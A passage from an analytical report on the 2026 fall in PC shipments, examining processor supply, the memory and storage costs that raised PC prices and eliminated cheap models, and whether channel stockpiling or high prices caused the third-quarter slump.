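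Intel was also moving some production from PC chips to server chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (2026) reports that Intel would convert equipment in Oregon from its newest process, 18A, to Intel 3, which it uses for Xeon server chips. Intel had planned to use that equipment for Panther Lake laptop chips, but Zinsner said weak PC demand had "freed up" the capacity. In the autumn of 2025, by contrast, Intel had diverted wafers from PC chips that it could have sold. The converted lines should start production in the second half of 2027, so the move cannot have reduced the supply of laptop chips in the third quarter of 2026.

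To end the server processor shortage, Intel needs more wafers and more substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the computer. It expects supply to be especially tight in the first half of 2027, even as the PC market keeps shrinking, and about 40% more substrate capacity in the second half.

An explosion at Intel's factory in Israel worsened the shortage, but only after Intel's third quarter had ended on September 26. Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Tumbles After-Hours* (2026) dates the explosion to October 14. It killed two workers and disrupted shipments of chips made with Intel's 10-nanometre process. Zinsner estimated the lost revenue at about $600 million over two quarters, according to International Business Times UK's *Intel Stock Sinks Over 20% as Chipmaker Warns PC Slowdown Will Persist* (2026).

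AMD described similar conditions in the PC market when it reported its results on November 3. Su told analysts that overall demand for AMD's products exceeded supply, but that PC "sell-through slowed late in the quarter" because of higher memory and component costs, according to TechRadar's *AMD CEO enrages gamers* (2026). AMD was planning for a double-digit percentage fall in PC shipments across the market in 2027 and was matching its deliveries to customers' sales to prevent them from overstocking, according to *AMD прогнозирует серьёзный спад рынка ПК в 2027 году* (2026).

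AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, repeated the forecast at a UBS conference on December 1 (*AMD CTO Says Falling PC Sales Could Free Up More Memory*). He expected PC volumes to decline in 2027 across AMD's whole range and said this would "free up more memory for server" (Tom's Hardware, *AMD CTO says high RAM prices 'will free up more memory'*). Some readers took this as AMD welcoming the decline of the PC. His explanation of the market matches Zinsner's account of Oregon, in which PC demand falls first and the supplies then go to servers.

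### Too few chips or too few buyers?

Processor shipments fell much less than PC shipments in the third quarter. Jon Peddie Research, another firm that counts processors, estimates that Intel and AMD shipped 60.8 million PC processors, 6.5% fewer than a year earlier, while PC shipments fell by 20–22%. If a lack of processors had held back PC shipments, processor shipments should have fallen about as much, or more.

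The split between laptops and desktops below comes from Jon Peddie's figures, as reported by TechRadar. The laptop row is the total minus desktops, and TechRadar estimated the desktop figure for the third quarter of 2026, so both are rough.

| PC processors shipped (millions) | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 45.8 | 48.9 | 44.1 | about −4% |
| Desktop | 19.2 | 14.0 | 16.7 | about −13% |
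| Total | about 65 | 62.9 | 60.8 | −6.5% |

Laptop processors fell by about 4%, while Omdia's figures show notebook shipments down 20.6%.

The timing further weakens the case for a processor shortage. Chipmakers deliver processors months before the finished PCs ship, so many of the laptops that left factories in the third quarter contained processors from the second. Total processor shipments normally dip slightly in the second quarter, but this year they rose more than 10% from the first. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs* reported in August that Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, attributed the rise to a large increase in supply from Intel, especially of laptop chips. Laptop makers had been short of chips over the winter but had plenty by the summer.

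Laptop processor shipments fell by more than 10% from the second quarter to the third. McCarron thinks PC makers may have bought some of their third-quarter chips early, in the second. AMD's PC processor shipments also fell, by a larger percentage than Intel's. PC makers had turned to AMD in the first quarter when Intel ran short, so AMD's fall suggests that they were no longer desperate for chips. AMD might instead have moved production to server chips, but Su said the reason was that fewer people were buying PCs.

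Shipment figures also show that there were enough processors for more PCs than vendors shipped. Excluding Apple, which designs its own processors, Omdia counted about 66 million PCs in the third quarter of 2025 and 51 million a year later. Intel and AMD's shipments of PC processors roughly matched that count in 2025 but exceeded it by 9 or 10 million in 2026. By IDC's higher count of PCs, the 2026 surplus was about 4 million. Some processors go to people who build their own desktops, and some PCs contain Arm chips, but both were also true in 2025. Peddie says that PC makers kept their stocks of processors lean, which makes the full size of the larger surplus doubtful. However, Intel's PC revenue was forecast to fall by more than 20%, as one would expect if customers had chips left over.

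Intel's profit margins also suggest weak demand. The operating margin of its PC business fell from 31.6% to 28.2% over the year, while that of its data-centre business rose from 23.4% to 41.5%, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026). A company that can't keep up with demand can usually charge more, as Intel did for server chips. The fall in the PC margin isn't clear evidence, though, because wafers bought from outside suppliers and a new manufacturing process also raised costs.

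Intel has a reason to blame memory makers rather than its own factories, but the analyst Patrick Moorhead points out that AMD, Dell, HP and Lenovo later reported weak PC demand too. *Intel Wasn't an 'Outlier' in PC Slump* (Sen) quotes his view that the substrate shortage and the Israeli factory were Intel's own problems, while the PC slump affected everyone. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said that customers were spending on servers and storage first and putting off new PCs. In April, when Intel was still short of PC chips, Tan and Zinsner were already planning for PC demand to weaken in the second half of the year. *AMD warns gaming revenue will plunge over 20%* (Thubron, 2026) reports that AMD gave a similar warning with its first-quarter results.

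Totals can hide shortages of particular chips. A laptop maker cannot put an AMD processor on a board designed for an Intel one, and a surplus of expensive processors does not help it build a $400 laptop. Intel had cut its cheap PC chips first. Olšan reports that, according to DigiTimes's sources, Intel was even considering dropping its low-cost Celeron and Pentium processors because they earn so little. Some cheap PCs may therefore not have been built for lack of a processor, but the shipment data cannot show how many because they are not broken down by price.

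The evidence for a continuing shortage is better for desktops. In the second quarter, desktop processor shipments were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead*, lists higher PC prices, a limited supply of graphics cards and the time of year as causes, which are mostly reasons for weak demand. But Intel had also been supplying too few desktop chips. When laptop demand weakened in the third quarter, desktop processor shipments rose by nearly a fifth from the second. McCarron guesses that Intel had moved silicon from laptop chips to desktop chips. Shipments usually rise at that time of year, but AMD's stayed roughly flat, so some customers had probably been waiting for Intel's chips.

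A lack of desktop processors in the spring could therefore have reduced desktop PC shipments in the summer. But by Omdia's count, desktops account for only about 3.6 million of the 15.6 million fall in PC shipments over the year. Even if the lack of processors caused the entire fall in desktop shipments, which is very unlikely, it would explain less than a quarter of the total fall.

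## How component costs raised PC prices and removed cheap models

A PC's bill of materials is the total cost of its parts, before assembly, transport and profit. Mynavi News (2026) reports Omdia's calculations for a standard PC that sold for $699 in the first quarter of 2025. Its parts cost $435 at the time, $665 in the second quarter of 2026 and $699 in the third, as much as the whole PC had sold for eighteen months earlier.

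### Where the extra $264 came from

The dollar amounts below come from multiplying Omdia's totals by each part's share of them.

| Part | Q1 2025 | Q3 2026 | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $22 | $140 | $118 | 45% |
| Storage | $48 | $154 | $106 | 40% |
| Processor | $131 | $147 | $16 | 6% |
| Everything else | $234 | $258 | $24 | 9% |
| Total | $435 | $699 | $264 | 100% |

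Memory and storage together rose from about $70 to $294, which accounts for $224 of the $264 increase. Memory cost more than six times as much as before, and storage about three times as much. Both increases roughly match the rise in contract prices, given that an SSD contains parts other than NAND flash.

The processor's cost rose by about an eighth, but its share of the total fell from 30% to 21% because the total grew much faster. Omdia's percentages are rounded, so the processor's cost could have risen by anywhere from $11 to $22, which is at most a twelfth of the total increase. Cyprus Mail reports that circuit boards and capacitors (small parts that steady the current) were also becoming more expensive.

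TrendForce's estimates are fairly close to Omdia's example, in which the processor, DRAM and SSD rose from 46% to 63% of a notebook's parts cost. In a March 2026 analysis quoted in PC Gamer's *As if PC hardware news couldn't get any gloomier*, TrendForce put their share at about 45% and expected it to reach 58% if prices kept rising. By October it expected 68% for a mainstream notebook, according to Khullar (2026), in *TrendForce expects declining global laptop shipments to slow manufacturing exodus from China*.

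HP's figures show how quickly memory and storage costs rose over the winter. Its finance chief, Karen Parkhill, told analysts that these components had made up 15–18% of the parts cost of its PCs a quarter earlier, and that HP now expected them to make up about 35% for the year. Engadget's *HP says RAM now accounts for more than a third* attributes all 35% to RAM, but the remark it quotes includes storage.

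### What a vendor can do about it

In early 2025, the $699 price left $264 after parts to cover assembly, transport, the shop's margin and the vendor's profit. The parts now cost $264 more, so the old price would cover only them.

The vendor can raise the price. Adding the $264 would bring it to $963, an increase of 38%. That would keep everyone's margins the same in dollars but lower them as a percentage of the price. To keep the percentages the same, the PC would have to sell for about $1,120, or 61% above the original price.

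TrendForce made a similar calculation in March for a notebook with a suggested price of $900. Memory and storage alone would add about 30% to the price, and more expensive processors would bring the increase close to 40%, for a total of about $1,260, according to Maruccia (2026), in *Laptops could soon cost 40% more, and you already know why*. TrendForce assumed that vendors and shops would keep their existing margins, so it was estimating the price if they passed on the full cost increase, not predicting what they would actually charge.

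A vendor that thinks buyers won't pay the higher price can accept a lower margin, fit less memory and storage, or drop the model. ICTbusiness' *PC Shipments Decline for the First Time Since 1Q25* (2026) reports that vendors responded in the second quarter by raising prices, offering fewer entry-level configurations, and favoring premium machines.

Dropping cheap models makes more sense when memory is scarce as well as expensive. Suppose a vendor can get only 1,600 GB of DRAM, enough for 200 laptops with 8 GB each or 100 with 16 GB. If it earns $20 on each 8 GB model and $150 on each 16 GB model, building the 16 GB models raises its profit from $4,000 to $15,000 but halves its shipments. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reports that vendors were moving scarce components to premium systems.

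### Why cheap PCs suffered most

Adding $150 to the cost of a laptop is equal to 30% of the price of a $500 model, but only 7.5% of the price of a $2,000 one. The real gap is narrower because expensive laptops usually have more memory and storage, so their costs rise by more dollars. But more of their price goes toward parts that have barely risen in price, such as the screen and the case. Their buyers are also less likely to abandon a purchase over $150.

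An extra $150 was realistic even early in the year. Rallies' *TechTarget’s Omdia Forecasts 12% PC Shipments Drop on 60% Memory Cost Surge* (2026) cites Omdia's estimate that the cost of memory and storage for mainstream PCs had risen by $90 to $165 since the first quarter of 2025.

Notebooks under $700 account for about 75 million sales a year, nearly 40% of all notebooks, according to IDC figures reported in MacRumors' *MacBook Neo Disrupts a PC Market in Decline, IDC Says* (2026). If vendors stopped making a quarter of these, notebook shipments would fall by almost 10%, unless the buyers chose something more expensive.

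### Laptops with 8 GB and 4 GB

If cost is proportional to capacity, halving the memory in Omdia's example would have saved about $11 in early 2025 and about $70 in the third quarter of 2026. This larger saving is why laptops with 8 GB of memory, which were being replaced by 16 GB models, came back. Windows Central (2026) tested three of them during the year: Dell's XPS 13, HP's OmniBook 5 and Acer's Swift Air 14.

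Apple also had a part in this when it launched the MacBook Neo in March, a $599 laptop with 8 GB of memory and a processor from its phones. Dell's new XPS 13 started at $699, or $599 for students, with 8 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. It used one of Intel's cheaper new processors, from the Wildcat Lake range. According to HotHardware (2026), the XPS 13 cost the same as a MacBook Neo with equal memory and storage.

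Qualcomm went lower still with the Snapdragon C, a processor for Windows laptops that start at $300. It uses an older design from the company's phone chips. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm aims Snapdragon C laptop chip at the budget laptop segment* (2026) reports that Acer's first model with the chip has at most 8 GB of memory. During the Black Friday sales in November, HP sold an OmniBook 3 with the same chip and only 4 GB of memory.

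These machines do less than the ones they replace. Microsoft requires 16 GB of memory for Copilot+ PCs, which can run certain AI features on the device, so the 8 GB models don't qualify. Cale Hunt of Windows Central found that Windows 11 ran well on 8 GB but could not imagine being happy with 4 GB.

Vendors also cut expensive configurations. MacRumors reports that Apple reduced the options for its Mac mini and Mac Studio desktops, and that buyers faced long waits for them.

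Cheap laptops were still available in 2026, but there were fewer of them and they often had less memory. IDC noted shortages of entry-level PCs in the first quarter, and in June it said vendors were struggling to maintain full ranges. Dell's US Chromebook shipments fell 47% in the second quarter, while the overall US Chromebook market shrank 10%. The Next Web's *The average American PC now costs more than $1,000* (2026) links Dell's decline to its decision to move components away from entry-level machines.

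### Average prices and real price rises

The average selling price is the revenue from PCs divided by the number sold, so it can rise even if nobody raises a price. For example, a vendor that sells 50 laptops at $500 and 50 at $1,000 has an average selling price of $750. If it halves production of the cheaper model, it sells 75 laptops at an average of $833, an increase of 11%, although neither model's price has changed.

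If the vendor also raises both prices by 25%, the average becomes $1,042, which is 39% above the original $750. The 39% overstates the price increase for each laptop, which is 25%. But both percentages may understate the effect on a buyer with $500 to spend, because the laptop they wanted may no longer be sold.

The figures for 2026 mix the two effects to different degrees:

| Measure | Period | Change | Affected by the loss of cheap models? |
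|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of US PC shipments | Q2 2026, from a year earlier | +12.0% | Yes |
| The same, business PCs | Q2 2026, from a year earlier | +19.0% | Yes |
| The same, consumer PCs | Q2 2026, from a year earlier | +9.7% | Yes |
| HP's PC revenue per unit | Mid-2026, from a year earlier | about +40% | Yes |
| US consumer prices of computers and peripherals | July to September 2026 | +5.3% | Very little |

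The first three rows come from Omdia's *US PC Shipments Grew 1.0% in 2Q26* (2026). They measure what vendors charged on delivery, mostly to distributors and retailers, and the overall average passed $1,000 for the first time. US shipments of PCs under $699 fell 6.5% in that quarter, while those above $1,500 rose 36.8%. A price rise alone can move a PC into a higher band, as when a $1,400 laptop goes up to $1,550, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that people chose better computers.

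The HP figure is calculated from TechSpot's report that HP's PC revenue rose 18% while the number of units fell 16%. It is probably the least reliable guide to prices in the table, because HP was selling a larger share of expensive AI PCs and the revenue may include more than PCs.

The US consumer price index is a better measure of real price rises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes it, sorts computers into high-end, mainstream and economy models, and replaces an old model with a newer one from the same class. The bureau's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI* explains that it then adjusts the price for differences in the processor, memory, storage, graphics card and monitor. If a $699 laptop's memory goes from 16 GB to 8 GB and it still costs $699, this should count as a price rise after the adjustment.

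The consumer price index for computers and peripherals fell 4% between September and December 2025, and in January 2026 it was still 1% below its September level, according to FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). DRAM contract prices had risen by almost half in the meantime. Even a flat index is unusual for computers, though. Counterpoint Research's *US inflation numbers show impact of memory shortage on PC prices* notes that the index later rose above its level of a year earlier for only the second time in 15 years. The first was during the COVID-19 pandemic.

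The sharpest rises in the latest figures came in the third quarter. The index rose 3.8% in August and 1.4% in September, then another 0.5% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The index excludes business purchases and includes tablets, printers and other equipment that needs less memory, so consumer PC prices probably rose by more than the combined 5.3% for August and September.

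Some individual products rose in price much more. The starting price of Microsoft's Surface Laptop rose 28%, from $899 at launch to $1,149. This may not be a price rise for the same machine, because a starting price also goes up when a company drops the cheapest version.

Price increases on individual models and the loss of cheap models both raised average prices, but the published figures don't show exactly how much each contributed. For a machine like the one in Omdia's example, higher part costs alone are enough to explain a price increase of more than a third.

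### Had prices caught up with costs?

Gartner's Namrata Banerjee said in October that higher memory and storage costs were "now fully reflected in PC pricing". Ishan Dutt of Omdia also said that the cost increases had fully reached the prices buyers pay. In the same Omdia press release, however, Dutt's colleague Ben Yeh said that vendors had raised prices several times but that the increases had "yet to fully offset the impact".

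These statements are compatible if Banerjee and Dutt were talking about timing and Yeh about amounts. PCs in shops in early 2026 often contained memory that vendors had bought before the worst price increases. Jacobs reports in *PC shipments could drop 20% by year's end* that large vendors with stocks of components could soften the effect for a while. By the third quarter those stocks no longer protected buyers, and shop prices reflected the expensive memory. Vendors could still have been recovering only part of the extra cost and absorbing the rest through lower margins.

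HP's 40% increase in revenue per PC doesn't contradict Yeh, even though it exceeds the 38% needed to cover the whole cost increase in Omdia's example. Some of HP's increase came from selling better machines, which also cost more to build.

Competition also held prices down. IDC thinks the MacBook Neo kept some cheap notebooks on the market that would otherwise have become more expensive. In October, IDC also expected shops with too much stock to run promotions. In late November, Dell offered an XPS 13 for $499, according to Windows Central's *RAM costs have "decapitated" the low-end PC market* (2026). Such discounts clear existing stock, but new laptops will still need expensive memory.

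### More revenue from fewer PCs

Revenue is the number of PCs sold times their average price, so it grows whenever the price rises by more than enough to make up for lost units. In the example above, the vendor's sales fell from 100 laptops to 75, but its revenue rose from $75,000 to about $78,000.

Across the whole market, too, revenue rose while shipments fell in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC. To offset the drop in shipments, the average price must have risen by at least 4–5%. Dell's PC division reported 20% more revenue in its latest quarter, and Lenovo's revenue from PCs and other devices grew by almost 30%. These companies' financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so their figures aren't directly comparable with IDC's shipments.

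US shipments rose 1.0% in the second quarter while revenue rose 13.1%, so almost all the revenue growth came from a higher average price.

In March, IDC forecast that PC shipments would fall 11.3% in 2026 as a whole (Ubrani and Reith, *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*, 2026). It still expected the market's value to grow 1.6% to $274 billion (Tom's Hardware, *2026 PC shipment forecast slashed amid memory shortages*, 2026). Those figures imply that the average price of a PC would rise from about $950 to $1,085.

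PC shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter, so revenue could grow only if the average price rose by more than 25%. Omdia mentions only "double-digit" increases at retailers, which could mean anything from 10% upwards. In December IDC forecast a rise of almost 35% for the fourth quarter, so an increase of around 25% in the third is plausible. If so, worldwide PC revenue was probably close to its level a year earlier, even with 16 million fewer PCs shipped.

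Higher prices can raise a vendor's revenue without raising its profit. In Omdia's example, a vendor that charged $963 would take in 38% more per PC but have the same amount left after paying for parts as before. If it also sold fewer PCs, it would make less profit.

### How buyers responded

Some people bought early to avoid the price rises, and many who hadn't bought by the summer put it off. According to ITPro, Banerjee thinks the lack of cheap models made it harder for consumers to afford a replacement. Banerjee also thinks businesses spent selectively on workstations and AI PCs instead of replacing whole fleets.

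Keeping old machines longer can substantially reduce purchases. An office with 1,000 PCs that replaces them every four years buys 250 a year. If it switches to five years, it buys 200, a fall of 20%. Many American companies could easily wait because they had replaced their PCs in 2025 before Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. It is less clear how much longer people are keeping their computers, because analysts mostly infer this from falling sales, and a household that decides against buying a new laptop may be using a phone or tablet more instead.

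IDC (2026) found that some consumers and businesses bought tablets in the first quarter because entry-level PCs were in short supply. Worldwide tablet shipments grew 2.4% that quarter. Memory is a smaller part of a tablet's cost than of a PC's, so vendors could delay raising tablet prices. IDC also attributes the growth to stockpiling, so it's hard to tell how many tablets replaced a PC.

In the second quarter, US PC shipments to government fell 24.4%, which The Next Web attributes to the pressure of higher prices on federal budgets. Consumer shipments rose 2.8% and education shipments rose 9.9%. American companies were paying 19% more per PC on average, partly because they wanted to secure a price before it rose again.

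Those shipments are a poor measure of how many PCs people were buying. Three large American sellers, Best Buy, CDW and Insight Enterprises, reported that higher prices had helped make up for weaker unit sales in their latest quarters (I-Connect007, 2026). Omdia published this in early September, so some end customers were already buying less before the full third-quarter fall appeared in the shipment figures.

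## Early stockpiling, high prices and scarce parts as explanations of the fall

The research firms agree that expensive memory led to the fall of more than 20% in PC shipments in the third quarter, but they differ on how. IDC and Omdia emphasise that vendors, distributors and retailers had stocked up in the first half of 2026 and then needed fewer new PCs. Gartner puts more weight on high prices and scarce parts. Shipments should recover once shops have sold their extra stock if stockpiling caused the fall, but will probably stay low for as long as PCs stay expensive if prices caused it.

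### Two ways to get ahead of a price rise

Early stockpiling means that vendors and the channel build up stock because they expect prices to rise. Early buying means that final buyers purchase a PC sooner than they otherwise would. Analysts usually call stockpiling "pull-in", but they use "pull-forward" for either, so Omdia's "pull-forward activity" in the first half of 2026 could cover both.

A simple identity separates them:

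shipments = sell-through + change in channel stock

Stockpiling by distributors and retailers changes channel stock but not sell-through. But when a company buys 20 laptops in April instead of August, sell-through rises in April and falls in August, while channel stock stays the same. Channel stock figures can therefore be used to detect stockpiling but not early buying. They also exclude finished PCs that a vendor hasn't yet shipped from its own warehouse.

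HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, estimated that business customers buying ahead of price rises had shifted about 2–3% of revenue into the quarter that ended in April, according to Barchart's *hp q2 earnings call highlights*. Partly for that reason, HP expected weaker PC revenue than usual in the following quarter. If buyers across the market made 2–3% of their second-quarter purchases then instead of in the third quarter, early buying would account for 1.4 to 2.1 million PCs, or 2 to 3 percentage points of the 20% fall. The true figure could be higher, since HP's estimate didn't include consumers, or lower, since some early buyers would otherwise have bought after September.

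### From growth to a fall of a fifth

The table uses IDC's figures. Where IDC has revised a total, both versions appear.

| Quarter | Shipments (millions) | Change from a year earlier | IDC's main explanations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 75.9, later 78.5 | +9.4% | Move to Windows 11, ageing PCs |
| Q4 2025 | 76.4 | +9.6% | End of Windows 10 support, stock bought before memory price rises |
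| Q1 2026 | 65.6 | +2.5% | Expected component price rises, Windows 10 migration, new models |
| Q2 2026 | 68.2, later 69.0 | −4.9%, later −3.8% | Memory shortage; vendors bringing stock forward |
| Q3 2026 | 62.7 | −20.1% | Earlier stockpiling, high prices, limited supply |

Stockpiling ahead of higher memory prices began in the fourth quarter of 2025, when vendors shipped 9% more PCs than a year earlier. In *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases*, Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) wrote that the emerging shortage had led buyers and brands to secure stock before prices rose. Gartner (2026) also reported increased inventory, but noted that demand had softened by the end of the quarter, while average selling prices were stable or slightly lower.

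Gartner counted 62.8 million PCs shipped in the first quarter of 2026, 4% more than a year earlier, but its analyst Rishi Padhi called this growth "artificially inflated" (Gartner (2026)). Padhi said it came from vendors and distributors stocking up, especially on low-margin products, before price rises expected in the second quarter, and not from genuine demand. Shipments grew by 2.4 million PCs. If purchases were no higher than a year earlier, channel stock must have grown by 2.4 million more than it did in early 2025, when companies were also stocking up, but ahead of US tariffs.

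At least some of that growth came from genuine demand, though. Gartner credited Apple's 12.7% increase, or 0.75 million PCs, mainly to strong demand for the MacBook Neo. *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence* (Bouchard and Ngatia, 2026) also lists Windows 10 migration and new products as reasons for the growth, alongside expected price rises. Windows Central's *HP, Lenovo, and Dell took the biggest hit as global PC shipments* (2026) adds panic buying, which is a form of early buying.

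In the second quarter, stockpiling could no longer keep shipments growing. IDC reported the first decline after nine quarters of growth, even though vendors had brought stock forward "as far as possible". Distributors and retailers were already worried about how much stock they held at the new prices. Ubrani and Bouchard did not expect another round of stockpiling and predicted in July that growth would slow sharply in the second half. The prediction was right, which supports their explanation, but they also based it on a weakening economy and a long memory shortage, so it doesn't show that stockpiling mattered most.

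Vendors and the contract manufacturers that build their PCs began cutting production in the third quarter, according to Omdia, while the channel was still working through high stock. Lilly (2026) explains in *PC Shipments Plunge 20% Amid Warning The Worst Is Yet To Come* that shipments normally rise in these months because of back-to-school shopping and company purchases. Shipments rose by about 9.5% from the second quarter to the third in 2025, according to IDC's revised figures, but fell by 9.1% in 2026.

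### What stockpiling could and could not hide

IDC and Omdia describe channel stock as high but do not give the number of PCs. An illustrative calculation can still show how much difference it could make. The calculation combines invented stock changes with IDC's shipment totals of 69.0 million PCs for the second quarter (reported by Mynavi News) and 62.7 million for the third.

| PCs added to stock in Q2 and shed in Q3 (millions) | Sell-through in Q2 (millions) | Sell-through in Q3 (millions) | Change between quarters | Q3 sell-through against year-earlier shipments |
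|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0 | 62.7 | −9.1% | −20.1% |
| 3 | 66.0 | 65.7 | −0.5% | −16.3% |
| 6 | 63.0 | 68.7 | +9.0% | −12.5% |

If distributors and retailers added 3 million PCs to their stock in the second quarter and reduced it by 3 million in the third, their customers bought about the same number in both. Changes in stock would then explain the whole 9.1% drop in shipments between the two quarters. Third-quarter purchases would still be about 16% below the 78.5 million PCs that vendors shipped a year earlier.

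If distributors and retailers had reduced their stock by 6 million PCs, purchases would have risen from spring to summer by about as much as shipments did in 2025, but would still have been an eighth below the year-earlier shipments. For purchases to have matched those shipments, their stock would have had to fall by 15.8 million PCs in three months. That is 12% of what vendors shipped in the first half of the year, and it would have left distributors and retailers with far less stock than anyone described in October.

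The last column compares purchases in 2026 with shipments in 2025, because there is no worldwide sell-through figure for 2025. If the channel also added 2 million PCs to its stock in the third quarter of 2025, perhaps for the Windows 10 deadline and the holidays, purchases that quarter were only 76.5 million, and the fall in the 3-million example shrinks to about 14%.

Adding several quarters together reduces the uncertainty about stock, because a PC shipped in spring and sold in summer counts as both shipped and sold in the same period. IDC's totals for January to September come to about 197 million in 2026 and 214 million in 2025, a fall of 8%. Purchases fell by about the same percentage if stock changed equally over the two periods. They fell by more if the channel's stock grew over those months in 2026 but not in 2025. If purchases held up better early in the year, when people were trying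 to buy before prices rose, they must have fallen by more than 8% in the summer.

### The Windows 10 deadline

Vendors shipped unusually many PCs in the third quarter of 2025, which made the fall a year later look larger. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. After that, owners who wanted regular security updates had to move to Windows 11, which many older PCs cannot run, or join Microsoft's Extended Security Updates programme. Gartner says the rising cost of these updates was one reason businesses replaced their hardware.

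ICT Business' *IT Spending Set to Grow 9.8 Percent in 2026, Exceeding $6 Trillion* reports that Omdia attributed that quarter's growth mainly to replacements ahead of the deadline. In Japan, where the deadline also mattered, a national programme to supply schools with computers added to demand, according to IDC.

Comparing with the third quarter of 2024 removes much of this effect. Gartner put shipments in that quarter at 64.6 million, so the 55.4 million in 2026 was about 14% lower than in 2024, compared with 22.4% lower than in 2025. Of the 15.9 million fall from 2025 to 2026, 6.7 million brought shipments back to the 2024 level and 9.2 million took them below it.

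Gartner published its figure of 64.6 million for the third quarter of 2024 a year after the quarter ended, when it had had time to correct its first count. Its figure of 55.4 million for the third quarter of 2026 is a first count, and if Gartner later raises it by 2%, the fall from 2024 becomes 12.5%. IDC's published figures give a fall of 9.5% from 69.3 million, but IDC has since raised its 2025 total by 3.4%, mainly by adding small brands. Raising its 2024 total by the same percentage would make IDC's fall 12.5% as well.

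Many companies, especially large ones, were already replacing PCs in 2024 because of the Windows 10 deadline, according to Gartner analyst Mikako Kitagawa (Gartner, 2024). Without those replacements, 2024 shipments might have been lower than 64.6 million, and the fall from 2024 to 2026 smaller than 14%.

The deadline also reduced purchases in 2026 directly, because many companies had just replaced their PCs. Some customers were still migrating early in the year. In October 2025 IDC expected demand for Windows 11 PCs to continue well into 2026, and it still counted the migration among the reasons for growth in the first quarter. By November 2026, Parkhill said the refresh was "mostly behind us", with a little left among consumers and small businesses (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*).

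But the Windows 10 deadline cannot explain why shipments fell by 9.1% between the second and third quarters of 2026, because that comparison doesn't involve 2025. It also doesn't explain why shipments kept growing for two quarters after October 2025 and then fell suddenly. Early stockpiling fits that timing better. While vendors were filling warehouses, the end of the Windows 10 replacements would hardly have shown in the shipment figures.

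Smartphone shipments also fell 20% in the third quarter, to their lowest for that quarter since 2021, according to Counterpoint research reported by ITPro. Counterpoint attributes the fall to memory costs and component shortages. Phones may have had stock problems of their own, but they had no Windows deadline, so the similar fall makes it hard to treat strong PC shipments in 2025 as the main reason for the PC slump.

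### "Rather than excess inventory"

Gartner's Namrata Banerjee attributed the third-quarter fall to higher prices, vendors' decisions about where to use scarce components, and a shift towards more expensive models, "rather than excess inventory". Ubrani of IDC said the channel had "loaded up on inventory early in the year" and now worried about having too much.

The disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Banerjee was contrasting 2026 with early 2023, the last time shipments were this low. Ubrani also said that high prices were suppressing demand, and IDC listed supply constraints among the causes. Gartner itself had reported in April that vendors and distributors were building up stock, which probably had to be sold later. Still, Banerjee's and Ubrani's explanations lead to different expectations about stock in shops and warehouses. High prices and scarce parts should also be considered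 separately, because high prices cause unsold PCs to pile up, while a shortage of parts prevents PCs from being built.

| | If the channel was selling off early purchases | If high prices deterred buyers | If scarce parts limited production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel stock | High in June, then falling | High or rising, because PCs sell slowly | Low |
| Discounts | Widespread until the stock is gone | On slow-selling models | Rare |
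| Retail unit sales | Fall much less than shipments | Fall about as much as shipments | Fall because models are missing |
| Order backlogs | Short | Short | Long |

HP's results for August to October are the best evidence on whether stock contributed to the fall. Its interim chief executive, Bruce Broussard, said that distributors and retailers had reported "slower sales and higher inventory levels" in the second half of the period, according to ChannelNews' *HP PC Revenue Jumps 14% As Unit Sales Plunge 29%*. Stock therefore probably played some part, at least for HP. This is consistent with Intel's account of PC makers trying to sell existing machines and with AMD's remark that sales to final buyers slowed late in the third quarter.

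Slower sales can also make stock high, because companies often measure stock by how many weeks it would last. A shop with 80 laptops that sells 10 a week has eight weeks of stock. If higher prices reduce its sales to 8 a week, the same 80 laptops last ten weeks. If the number of PCs in the channel was rising, by the identity above, purchases were even lower than shipments. Broussard's remark therefore supports Banerjee's argument about prices but undermines her argument about stock.

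The dates may explain some of this. The second half of HP's quarter ran from about mid-September to the end of October, so much of that half came after the period Gartner described. Stock might have been manageable in July and excessive by October. But the dates are less likely to explain all of the difference, because Omdia reported high stock during the third quarter and IDC reported that distributors were worried as early as July.

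HP's forecast also suggests that conditions worsened in the autumn. In August, HP assumed that its PC shipments would fall by a high-teens percentage from May to October as higher prices weighed on demand, according to Futurum Group's *HP Q3 FY 2026*. Shipments had already fallen 16% from May to July, so HP was expecting a fall of roughly 20% from August to October. The actual fall was 29%. Overstocked distributors could have cut their orders that abruptly, and buyers could have cut their purchases just as abruptly if prices had reached the limit of what they would pay.

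HP's own inventory is less useful because it includes parts and printers, and its value rises with component prices even if the number of items stays the same. It grew to $12.3 billion, enough for 84 days, up from 73 in the previous quarter. *HP Inc-Aktie* (2026) interprets this growth as a precaution against rising memory prices.

Best Buy, the American electronics chain, gave a rare figure for units sold to final buyers. In the quarter to October 31, its unit sales of computing products fell by a mid-teens percentage while their average selling price rose about 25%, according to Modern Retail's *Best Buy sales outperform even as computing gets more expensive*. Together, these changes would have raised computing revenue by 5% to 8%. Best Buy's new chief executive, Jason Bonfig, said demand had held up better than the company expected.

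The mid-teens percentage fall in Best Buy's sales was smaller than the 20–22% fall in worldwide shipments, but much too large to be explained by shops merely selling off PCs they had bought early. Over the same three months, HP shipped 31% fewer consumer PCs. Shops selling existing stock could explain some of the difference between HP's fall and Best Buy's, but some of it must be due to customers choosing other brands.

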